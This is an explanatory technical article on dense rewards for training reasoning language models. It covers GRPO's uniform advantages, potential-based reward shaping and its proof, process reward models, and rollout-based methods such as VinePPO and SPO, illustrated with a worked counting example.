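# Reward shaping and learned reward models as sources of dense reward for reasoning tasks

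## Sparse correctness feedback and two ways to make it dense

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts it so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models use these methods to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Mathematics and programming suit the approach because a simple program can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against tests. The reward is usually 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else.

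An *outcome reward* of this kind takes little compute, but it arrives only once, at the end of the solution. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts the length of a solution at about 500 tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) for school-level problems and more than 30,000 for some hard competition mathematics. A single 1 or 0 doesn't show which of those tokens helped. Researchers have therefore looked for a *dense reward*, one that arrives at many points along the solution. *Reward shaping* uses a formula to add terms to the outcome reward and speed up learning. A *reward model* is a second network trained to predict how good a solution or a step is. The two approaches overlap, and some researchers prefer to leave the reward sparse.

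### A solution as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a rule for which state follows an action, and a reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) maps text generation onto this scheme. The state is the problem plus the part of the solution written so far, or the *prefix*. The action is the next token. Adding that token to the prefix gives the next state, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of token. The reward is zero until the last token, when the checker's verdict determines it. Much work on reasoning instead treats a whole step, such as one line of a derivation, as a single action, and the same definitions apply.

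The *policy*, written π(a | s), is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible next token or step a probability. From any prefix s, a given policy has some chance of going on to the correct answer, and that chance is the prefix's *value*, V(s). (In general, value means expected future reward. With a single reward of 1 or 0 at the end, the expectation is simply a probability.) The *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the same chance once the policy has taken a particular action a from s. The difference between the two is the *advantage*:

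A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A step that doesn't end the solution leads to exactly one new prefix, s′, and earns no reward, so Q(s, a) equals V(s′). The step's advantage is therefore the change it makes in the success rate, V(s′) − V(s). For the last step, the outcome reward replaces V(s′). One can estimate a value by sampling *rollouts*, which are completions that start from the prefix, and finding the fraction that reach the correct answer.

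In an invented example, a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5, and it writes a five-step solution.

| Step | Content | Success rate before | Success rate after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan: add the multiples of 3 and of 5, subtract the multiples of 15 | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| 2 | Restatement of the plan in other words | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
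| 3 | Error: 33 multiples of 3, 20 of 5, but only 5 of 15 | 0.50 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| 4 | Correction: a list of the multiples of 15 shows that there are 6 | 0.125 | 0.75 | +0.625 |
| 5 | Correct answer: 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 | 0.75 | 1 | +0.25 |

From the start of the problem, this policy succeeds one time in four. A sound plan doubles that chance, and the restatement leaves it unchanged. After the miscount, only one rollout in eight recovers, since the policy seldom goes back to check. The correction raises the success rate above its level before the error, because the counting is now done and only a sum remains. The five advantages add up to 0.75, the difference between the starting value of 0.25 and the final reward of 1. All these numbers depend on the policy. A stronger model might catch the miscount nearly every time, in which case step 3 would barely lower its success rate.

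### One score for every token

Policy-gradient methods train the model by changing its parameters in the direction that increases expected reward, J. The basic formula for that direction is

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Q(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Each term raises the probability of an action the policy took, in proportion to that action's Q-value. The exact Q-values are unknown, so REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this type, substitutes the final reward for each one. Yang and colleagues note that this estimate is unbiased but has high variance, meaning it is right on average over many samples but can be far off in any one.

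Subtracting a *baseline*, a number that does not depend on the action, from the reward reduces the variance. The average update stays the same because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so the baseline's effects on them cancel out on average. V(s) is a natural baseline, and subtracting it turns the Q-value in the formula into the advantage. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, trains a second network to estimate V(s). This network is typically about as large as the language model, and training it to give accurate values at every token is hard when only the last token earns a reward.

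Those two difficulties are the reasons that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives for a cheaper method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has since become a workhorse of reasoning training. For each problem the policy writes a group of G solutions. The algorithm collects their scores r₁ to r_G and computes for solution i

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

GRPO uses the group's average score as the baseline, so it does not need a value network. It uses Aᵢ as the advantage of every token in solution i.

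Suppose the five-step solution is one of two correct solutions in a group of eight. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution receives +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The miscount in step 3, its correction and the redundant restatement all receive the same +1.73.

The *credit assignment problem* is working out which parts of a solution deserve credit or blame for its result. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) attributes it directly to the sparsity of the outcome reward. GRPO relies on averaging over many groups. Miscounts appear more often in failed solutions than in successful ones, so the algorithm discourages them overall even though it rewards some of them. This averaging takes many samples, and the number needed presumably grows with the number of tokens that share each score. Zhang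 calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter solutions. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model trained with GRPO, averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition.

### When every attempt fails

Averaging needs some variation to work on. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived what a GRPO update amounts to when the scores are 1 or 0. If k of the G solutions are correct, the update for that problem (leaving aside some stabilizing terms) is exactly

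g = σ · (s̄₊ − s̄₋), where σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here s̄₊ is the average direction that would make the correct solutions more likely, and s̄₋ is the same for the incorrect ones. The bracket sets the direction of the update, towards the correct solutions and away from the incorrect ones, and σ, the standard deviation of the scores, scales it. In a group of eight, σ is 0.5 with four correct solutions and 0.33 with one. If none or all of the eight are correct, σ is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

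A policy that solves a problem with probability p produces such a silent group with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. In the example, where p = 0.25 and G = 8, this is about 10%. For a problem that the policy solves one time in twenty, it is 66% at the same group size. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. At a group size of 8, 44% of the problems would yield no update, and at a group size of 64, 17% still would not. The model had solved 7.2% of the problems on every attempt and 4.0% on none, and by this estimate those problems would yield no update at any group size. These shares are for one fixed model and would differ for another model or change during training.

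Two popular variants of GRPO still provide no learning signal from problems that the policy never solves. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, which removes the extra weight that GRPO places on very easy and very hard problems. DAPO saves computation by discarding groups whose answers all receive the same reward and sampling other problems to fill the batch.

The missing signal matters mainly when every solution in a group is wrong, because when every solution is correct, the policy has already learned to get the answer. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that when all the solutions in a group share the same wrong approach, GRPO doesn't penalize that approach either, because no solution scores below the average. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated the effect with 190 problems that a small mathematics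 model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the main force left on the policy was the KL penalty, which holds it close to a reference model.

It is harder to establish how much the missing updates reduce performance in practice. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems with no correct solution and the model's relative performance. But a weaker checkpoint would fail more problems outright anyway, so the correlation can't show how much of the shortfall comes from the missing updates.

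*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested whether dense rewards for partial progress help a model that never finds a correct answer. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, reads a list of the edges of a star-shaped graph, in which ten branches of length ten leave a central node, and must write out the path from the centre to a named endpoint. Prakash and Buvanesh trained it with outcome rewards alone, with a method that encourages diverse attempts, and with two methods that reward each step by the change in success rate across rollouts. All four ended with a success rate of zero. The step rewards gave no signal because, when no rollout succeeds from any prefix, every value is zero and so is every difference between values.

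Changing the training data did work. When Prakash and Buvanesh made half of the problems smaller graphs, with five branches of length five, the model learned the large ones too, from outcome rewards and with the same algorithm. The choice of easier problem mattered. With two-branch graphs, the model learned to explore only two branches, and with very short branches, it learned to look the answer up directly in the edge list. This is a single puzzle and a small model, but any method that measures values by sampling can spread a signal over the steps of a solution only where some rollouts already succeed.

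### Search has the same need

A model can also use computation to search among possible solutions to a problem, without any training. In *best-of-N*, the simplest form, the model writes N complete solutions, a scorer rates them, and the highest-rated one becomes the answer. *Beam search* extends several partial solutions, or prefixes, by one step, keeps the few that score best, and repeats. *Tree search* keeps the branches it has explored in a tree, so that it can return to an earlier prefix when a later one scores poorly.

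Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, describe the best-known version, Monte Carlo tree search, as a cycle of four phases. The algorithm selects a path down the existing tree, expands the tree with new steps sampled from the model, runs rollouts from there to estimate how promising the new prefix is, and passes the result back up to every prefix on the path. During selection it picks the action that maximizes

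Q(s, a) + c · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

where N(s) counts the visits to a prefix and N(s, a) the times the algorithm has taken action a from it. The first term favours steps that have done well so far. The second favours steps that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the balance between them.

Best-of-N needs only a score for complete solutions. The other two methods have to judge a solution before it has an answer. In the running example, a beam search that keeps one prefix should drop this solution after step 3 if another prefix still has a success rate of 0.50, but it needs estimates of both rates to do so. Training also needs scores for prefixes. The checker can compare the final answer with the correct one, but it gives a single verdict on the whole solution, whereas a score for each prefix would show where the success rate rose or fell.

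*When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a later survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between rewards used in search and in reinforcement learning. In search, the reward guides the model through one problem without changing the model, while in reinforcement learning it permanently changes the model's parameters. A misleading score therefore spoils one answer during search, but during training it can become part of how the model reasons. Developers also combine the two methods by training models on solutions found through search.

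### Two ways to score the steps

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024 but disclosed little about its training beyond the use of reinforcement learning. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) offers a roadmap for reproducing o1, and its chapter on reward design shows how the two ways of making reward dense are related.

An outcome reward is sparse, and it can reward a solution that has the right answer but faulty steps. A *process reward* also scores the intermediate steps. Pan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a five-line solution that goes wrong in the fourth line. The outcome reward marks the whole solution as incorrect, while the process reward marks three lines as correct and two as incorrect. The outcome reward is the special case in which all intermediate rewards are zero. Pan and colleagues add the process reward to the decision process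 by placing a reward on the last token of each step and zero on the tokens in between.

Learned reward models come in two kinds. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) predicts whether a complete solution is correct, which is useful when no answer key is available. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step. GRPO can work with either. *DeepSeekMath* includes a variant in which a PRM scores the steps of every solution in the group. The algorithm normalizes those scores and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalized scores from its own step to the last.

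Zeng and colleagues sort reward design methods by the source of the signal. Some methods take it from the environment (a compiler, a test suite, an answer key) or from a model that simulates the environment. Others learn it from data, such as people's preferences between two responses or examples of expert behaviour. They put reward shaping in a separate category, for methods that turn an existing but uninformative reward into a denser one. The classical form adds the change in a *potential*, a number assigned to each prefix, and a 1999 theorem guarantees that this leaves the best policy unchanged.

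The roadmap also lists *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) under shaping, though most readers would classify it elsewhere. Wang and colleagues sampled eight rollouts from each step of a solution and labelled the step by whether any of them reached the correct answer. They then trained a model to predict the labels, and used it both to pick the best of many solutions and to supply a reward after each step in training. The model is a PRM, and they call it one, but the roadmap counts the method as shaping because the step scores derive from the outcome reward. Yang and colleagues' survey instead places PRMs with rollout labels under reward modelling and reserves shaping for additions to the base reward, including signals of step-by-step progress.

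Both classifications are valid. The first is based on where the signal comes from and the second on its role in training, so a method like *Math-Shepherd* fits under either heading. The two terms are clearer when they name different parts of a method. *Shaping* is the formula that combines extra reward with the outcome reward. A *reward model* is a learned source of the values used in such a formula or to guide a search.

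The example shows that the source of the success rate and the reward formula can be chosen independently. After the miscount in step 3, the success rate is 0.125. A researcher can measure it by running eight rollouts and seeing one succeed, or use a trained PRM to predict it from the text. In either case, using the success rate itself as the reward gives step 3 +0.125, while using the change in the success rate gives it −0.375. The first formula gives a small positive reward to a mistake, and it also gives 0.50 to the restatement in step 2. More accurate values would not fix this, because the values in the table are already exact.

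## The case for reward shaping

Researchers learned from bonuses that went wrong to reward changes rather than levels. The idea of shaping comes from psychology. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025), B. F. Skinner proposed it in 1938 as a way to build up complex behaviour in animals by guiding them through simple actions.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) applied the idea to an agent that had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because part of every circle leads towards the goal.

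Klassen (2016) quotes this account in lecture slides and reduces the problem to a corridor with four positions and a goal at the end. Every move has a reward of −1, except the last one into the goal, which has a reward of 100. If a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each of the other forward moves, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still earns −1. An agent that shuttles between two positions then gains 1 per round trip, so it earns more the longer it delays reaching the goal. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes the same problem in robot soccer, where an agent that earns a bonus for getting the ball vibrates against it without ever trying to score.

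Subtracting 3 from the reward for every step back fixes the problem in the corridor. Equivalently, we can give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and add the change in potential to the agent's reward whenever it moves. This is called potential-based shaping. A round trip then adds 3 and subtracts 3, leaving the agent with only the penalty for its two moves.

### The theorem and its proof

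Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. Let Φ(s) be any function that assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from s to s′, add to its ordinary reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, and F is the change in potential. The theorem is that a policy is optimal with the added reward if and only if it is optimal without it. This holds for any potential, even a badly mistaken one, as long as it is zero wherever an episode ends.

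Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof for tasks that end. Take a solution that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)]

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), and the second subtracts the same amount. Each later potential likewise appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the two ends survive:

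total shaping reward = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential Φ is zero at the end, the shaping rewards contribute only −Φ(s₀) to the total reward. The starting state s₀ is the problem, which the policy doesn't choose. Shaping therefore shifts the total reward of every solution to that problem by the same constant, and whichever policy had the highest expected reward before still has it.

The argument proves more than the theorem requires. A constant shift preserves the whole ranking of policies, and also the distances between them. A policy that falls 0.02 short of the best one without shaping falls 0.02 short with it. The same cancellation works from any intermediate state s onwards, so for every policy π

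V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where the primes mark values under the shaped reward. Both quantities fall by the same amount, and the advantage, which is their difference, does not change at all.

Two extensions matter for language models. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that the invariance holds when the policy is also rewarded for keeping its choices varied, in finite tasks with deterministic transitions and γ = 1, which is the setting of text generation. The potential may also change during training, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes, citing a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko, so designers can improve it as they go. The added rewards must still be differences between successive potentials, which rules out arbitrary bonuses that vary over time.

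### The five steps with shaping

In the counting problem, let the potential of each prefix be its success rate, the potential of the finished solution be zero, and γ = 1.

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Shaping reward | Outcome reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Plan | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 2 Restatement | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 Miscount | 0.50 | 0.125 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.375 |
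| 4 Correction | 0.125 | 0.75 | +0.625 | 0 | +0.625 |
| 5 Correct answer | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | 1 | +0.25 |

The totals add up to 0.75, which is the outcome reward of 1 minus the starting potential of 0.25. If the model had written 48 in the last step, that step would have received −0.75 and the whole solution −0.25. Correct solutions always total 0.75 and wrong ones −0.25, whatever the intermediate steps, so shaping preserves the difference of 1 between them.

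Ten more restatements after step 2 would earn no reward, because each leaves the success rate at 0.50. If the reward were the success rate itself, each restatement would earn 0.50, for a total of 5, or five times the reward for the correct answer.

Potential-based shaping keeps padding from raising the total reward even when the potential is inaccurate. If a crude potential rises by 0.02 with every restatement, ten restatements earn an extra 0.20. The solution loses that 0.20 when the potential drops to zero at the end, so its total is still the outcome reward minus the starting potential.

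### Why the potential must be zero at the end

Ng and colleagues left the shaping reward undefined at goal states, reasoning that an agent takes no actions after reaching one. Grześ showed that this isn't enough, because the reward for moving into the goal still includes the goal's potential.

His counterexample has two final states. Entering the first earns nothing and entering the second earns 100, so the second is better. If the first has a potential of 1,000, the second has a potential of 10, and the agent starts from a state with potential zero, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent then prefers the wrong final state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential of the final states to zero fixes this, but cancelling the shaping reward on the final move does not, because the potentials one state earlier can cause the same problem. The rule applies to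 any state in which an episode stops, including one where it ran out of time.

If a task has a single final state and γ = 1, any fixed potential at that state is harmless because it adds the same amount to every episode. With discounting, the amount depends on the episode's length, so the potential should be zero even if there is only one final state. A language model has a different final state for each text it might finish, so a potential that scores a finished solution for its clarity or apparent soundness changes the task.

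*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) shows how easy it is to miss the requirement that the final potential be zero. Its method gives a wrong solution 0 and a correct one 0.8, plus up to 0.2 more according to a learned score for the quality of the reasoning. The paper derives the extra term as potential-based shaping and offers a proof that the optimal policies stay the same. But the score of the finished solution remains in the paper's telescoping sum, so the final potential is not zero. Under this reward, a policy that is always correct but scores close to 0 for quality earns about 0.8 on average, while one that is correct nine times in ten and scores close to 1 earns about 0.9. The new reward therefore favours the second policy, although the outcome reward favours the first.

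A policy that could both answer correctly and earn the full bonus would be optimal with or without the bonus, which limits the harm from changing the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 46.0% across five mathematics benchmarks after training with the bonus, compared with 44.0% after training on the outcome reward alone. The bonus is meant to favour better-reasoned solutions among the correct ones, so it has to change the set of optimal policies.

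### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward does not have the potential-based form, it may make a suboptimal policy look best. Parr's slides note that there will be some decision process in which the bonus can be exploited. Such a bonus may be harmless in a particular task, but a designer who knows nothing about how actions lead to states can't be sure that it is.

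The original proof assumed no knowledge of the transitions, so that any action might lead from any state to any other. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) uses a much weaker assumption, that wherever two next states are possible, the agent could have a separate action for reaching each. It covers discounted tasks that never end, and treats a final state as one that leads back to itself. Text generation meets the condition on actions, since each token leads to its own new prefix.

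Unlike the bicycle, which can return to a place it has been, a language model cannot return to an earlier prefix, because everything it writes makes the prefix longer. Each prefix therefore has exactly one history. With γ = 1, this means one can write *any* step bonus as a difference in potential, by defining the potential of a prefix as the sum of the bonuses collected so far. Even a bonus of 0.1 for every restatement has this form. It violates the theorem's conditions only at the end, where the accumulated potential is not zero and differs from one solution to the next. For reasoning tasks, the theorem therefore requires only that the total bonus be the same for every finished solution to a given problem.

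Many bonuses in use do not meet that requirement. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that repeated bonuses for each step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate, but it can still change which episodes the agent prefers. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) convert one family of such bonuses, those that reward exploration, into a potential-based form that preserves the set of optimal policies. In two small grid environments, this prevented the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could also speed up training.

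A designer who knows the task has more freedom. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of one particular decision process. A new reward R′ qualifies if there is some function Ψ, which plays the part of a value function, such that

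E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal to begin with. In words, the new reward may do as it likes with bad actions as long as they stay worse than the good ones. An extra penalty for giving no answer at all is an example. No optimal policy leaves a solvable problem blank, so the penalty doesn't affect which policies are optimal. It can, however, reorder the imperfect ones, by making a policy that guesses look better than one that gives up. Potential-based shaping never does that. The wider class also demands knowledge of which actions are optimal, and a designer who had that would hardly need to train the policy.

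### Shaping acts as a baseline

Invariance applies to the policy that training would eventually reach. Whether shaping helps during training depends on the algorithm, and for policy-gradient methods the telescoping sum shows precisely whether it does.

These methods weight each action by the reward that follows it. Write Gₜ for the sum of ordinary rewards from step t to the end. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, the shaping rewards over the same stretch add up to −Φ(sₜ), so the weight on step t becomes

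Gₜ − Φ(sₜ)

The potential has turned into a baseline, and like any baseline that does not depend on the action, it leaves the expected gradient alone. In symbols, its contribution at a given prefix is

Φ(s) · Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Φ(s) · ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = Φ(s) · ∇1 = 0

In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove the general result, with discounting, that the added reward can change the variance of a policy-gradient method's updates but not their average. They count this among the limitations of shaping.

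The miscount in step 3, for example, has a shaped reward of −0.375, but REINFORCE still reinforces it in this sample. The solution goes on to succeed, so the step's weight is 1 − 0.50, or +0.50. The algorithm discourages the miscount only on average, over many samples. After the miscount, one rollout in eight succeeds and gives the step a weight of +0.50, while seven in eight fail and give it −0.50, for an average of −0.375. Without shaping, the weights would be 1 and 0, and the average 0.125. The policy-gradient update would still point the same way on average, because the alternatives to the miscount would have a higher average weight. An algorithm can penalize the miscount immediately by crediting each step with only its own reward, but shaping is then no longer equivalent to a baseline.

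How much the variance changes depends on the potential. At the start of the counting problem the policy succeeds one time in four. Leaving aside that some solutions produce larger gradients than others, the variance rises and falls with the average squared weight:

| Potential of the starting prefix | Weight if correct | Weight if wrong | Average squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
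| 0.25 (current success rate) | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 (success rate of a perfect policy) | 0 | −1 | 0.75 |

The current success rate is the best potential, and any potential more than twice as high is worse than no shaping. Gupta and colleagues reach the same conclusion for one-step tasks and warn that the value of an optimal policy is likely to exceed this limit early in training, when the actual policy is still weak. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) describes the current policy's value as the standard foundation for baselines in reinforcement learning. The baseline that minimizes the variance also accounts for the size of each gradient, which typically takes a lot of computation.

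Potential-based shaping alone can make only a limited contribution to training on reasoning tasks. PPO's value network already supplies a baseline at every token, so using the same values as a potential would add little. GRPO has no value network, but in its ordinary form it uses only the total score of each solution. Shaping lowers every score in a group by the potential of the starting state, Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group's average cancels that constant, so the update is identical. A group in which every solution fails still provides no learning signal. GRPO can benefit from shaping only if it uses the rewards of individual steps.

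### Shaping acts as a first guess

Much of the early work on shaping used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimate of Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After each move, it shifts the relevant entry by a fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

which compares the reward received, plus the best estimate for the next state, with the old entry. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s.

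Both learners' errors contain the extra terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). For the first learner, they are part of the reward. For the second, they appear because its estimate for the next state and its old entry are each higher by that state's potential. If the two go through the same experiences, they make the same changes to their tables at every step, so their entries always differ by exactly Φ, which is the same for all actions in a given state. Common ways of choosing an action, such as taking the one with the highest estimate or choosing at random with a bias toward higher estimates, depend only on the gaps between actions, so both learners behave identically.

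This explains why shaping is both safe and useful. A learner that keeps correcting its initial values isn't bound by them, but good ones can greatly reduce exploration. Wiewiora notes that when an agent has to find a goal, initial values that are too low may lead to a search whose length grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the initial values are optimistic and the environment is deterministic, the growth is only polynomial. A poor potential can therefore slow learning considerably, even though the optimal policy stays optimal.

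Ng and colleagues tested potentials that were rough estimates of a state's value. In one experiment, an agent crossed a grid and received a reward of −1 per step. Each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction, so a state's value was roughly the negative of the remaining distance divided by 0.8. They tried both this estimate and half of it as the potential. In another experiment, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it already had. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports that such potentials substantially reduced learning time. These are toy problems, but the method only requires an estimate of how much of the task remains.

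A language model has no table of prefixes that a designer could fill in beforehand. Wiewiora thought shaping might still be worthwhile without such a table, because any function of the state can serve as a potential, even when the learner represents states in a more restricted way. A separate model that estimates the value of a prefix would be such a function.

### The ideal potential

If the potential serves as a first guess at the value of each state, the best choice is the *optimal value* V*(s), the highest expected reward that any policy could obtain from s. With Φ = V*, the shaped optimal value is V*(s) − V*(s), which is zero everywhere. Optimal actions then have a Q-value of zero, and all other actions have negative Q-values. In a deterministic task, the agent can therefore tell from the next reward alone whether its action was optimal.

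*Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) argues that earlier work had underrated this gain in credit assignment. Parr makes the same point with value iteration, a planning method that repeatedly updates its estimates for all states until they stop changing. When started from zero with V* as the potential, value iteration converges after one iteration.

Even an exact V* would be of little use as a potential for written reasoning, although the practical advice is to approximate it because nobody knows it in advance. After the miscount in step 3, a perfect policy would go back, recount the multiples of 15 and answer 47, so the optimal value of that prefix is still 1. The same is true of every other prefix that leaves the model room to recover. With V* as the potential, the first four steps would all receive zero and a wrong final answer would receive −1, so the reward would be as sparse as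 before. The miscount lowers the success rate only of a policy that makes mistakes and often fails to notice them, and a researcher can estimate that rate by sampling rollouts.

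## Shaping with success rates measured by sampling

Measuring a success rate requires only the language model and an answer key. A program cuts a finished solution into segments, and the model generates m rollouts from each cut. The potential of a prefix is the share of its rollouts that reach the known answer, and each segment's reward is the change in potential across the segment.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, point out that measuring success rates by sampling suits language models because they can resume from any point in a text, while most reinforcement learning environments can restart only from the beginning. Zhang cautions that a model that rereads a prefix may not be in exactly the same internal state as when it wrote it, so the measured rate strictly applies to the resumed text.

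### The noise in eight rollouts

If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the estimate from m rollouts is right on average and has a standard deviation of

√( p(1 − p) / m )

For eight rollouts and a true success rate of 0.50, this is 0.18. A segment's reward is the difference between two such estimates. Their errors are independent, so the variances add up, and between two prefixes with success rates of 0.50 the standard deviation of the difference is 0.25. In the counting problem, the noise is about as large as some of the changes it should reveal:

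| Step | True change in success rate | Standard deviation with 8 rollouts per cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Plan | +0.25 | 0.23 |
| 2 Restatement | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 Miscount | −0.375 | 0.21 |
| 4 Correction | +0.625 | 0.19 |
| 5 Correct answer | +0.25 | 0.15 |

The restatement should get a reward of zero, but its measured reward is exactly zero only one time in five. It seems to raise or lower the success rate by at least 0.25 about 45% of the time. The miscount is easier to detect, because its measured reward is zero or positive only 7% of the time. Halving the noise takes four times as many rollouts.

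Training can tolerate much of the sampling error in these success rates. An error at one cut doesn't change the solution's total reward, because the intermediate potentials cancel out. The errors also average out over many solutions. The outcome reward alone is noisier, because it amounts to a single rollout from the end of each segment. At a success rate of 0.50, a single rollout has a standard deviation of 0.50, compared with 0.18 for the average of eight.

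Kazemnejad and colleagues trained a model of 1.1 billion parameters using one, three and nine rollouts from each point where a solution was cut. Accuracy rose with each increase. More rollouts slowed each training iteration but made training faster overall.

### Rollouts to the end of the solution

VinePPO runs PPO without a value network. It samples nine rollouts at each boundary between reasoning steps, uses the measured change in success rate across a step as the advantage of every token in that step, and discards the rollouts. The potential is the policy's own value, so crediting each step with only the change across that step still gives the correct policy-gradient update on average.

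Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the rollouts with the value network they replace by measuring the success rates of individual prefixes with 256 rollouts each. The network's predictions eventually came within 0.05 of these rates about 65% of the time, and VinePPO's estimates were that close 70–90% of the time. An estimate from nine rollouts can't come within 0.05 of a true rate of 0.50, because the nearest possible values are 4/9 and 5/9. Most prefixes must therefore have had success rates near 0 or 1, where sampling is much less noisy.

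The network did worse at comparing steps. When picking the best of five candidate next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training, even though its explained variance, a standard measure of fit, was between 0.7 and 0.9. A value network can apparently learn which problems are easy without learning which steps are good.

VinePPO's iterations took up to twice as long as PPO's for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. It still matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took with the larger model and about one third with the smaller. The problems came from school and competition math and had fairly short solutions.

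Most steps in those solutions hardly changed the success rate, so many of the rollouts revealed little. *Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO; Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides each solution into segments based on where the model was uncertain. It marks every token to which the model gave a low probability, since the solution could easily have gone another way there. For short solutions, it ends a segment after every five marked tokens and samples nine rollouts at each cut. A segment's advantage is again the change in measured success rate, but only its marked tokens receive it.

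On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a 1.1-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% with SPO and 45.7% with GRPO. Much of that gap may have little to do with rollouts. When Guo and colleagues restricted GRPO's updates to low-probability tokens, as SPO does, it reached 53.6% without any extra sampling. The measured success rates add about 3 points when both methods use the restriction and about 9 when neither does. Using very short segments helped little. Segments with two marked tokens did slightly better than those with five, while those with a hundred did much worse.

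Full rollouts take a lot of compute when solutions are long. If a program cuts a solution into eight equal segments and samples eight rollouts at each of the seven cuts, the 56 rollouts are on average half as long as the solution and together contain 28 times as many tokens. For a solution of 23,000 tokens, the average for DeepSeek-R1, that is about 640,000 extra tokens. Guo and colleagues left VinePPO out of their long-reasoning experiments because they considered it impractical there.

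They solve this by sampling a tree. The model writes six opening segments, continues each of them in six ways, and completes each continuation in six ways, for 216 full solutions. A branch's success rate is the average of the success rates of the branches that grow from it. Its advantage is its success rate minus the average for all the branches that share its prefix. That average is the prefix's measured success rate, so the advantage is still the change in success rate over the segment. Every segment in the tree can serve as a training example, so the method doesn't discard the samples it used for measurement.

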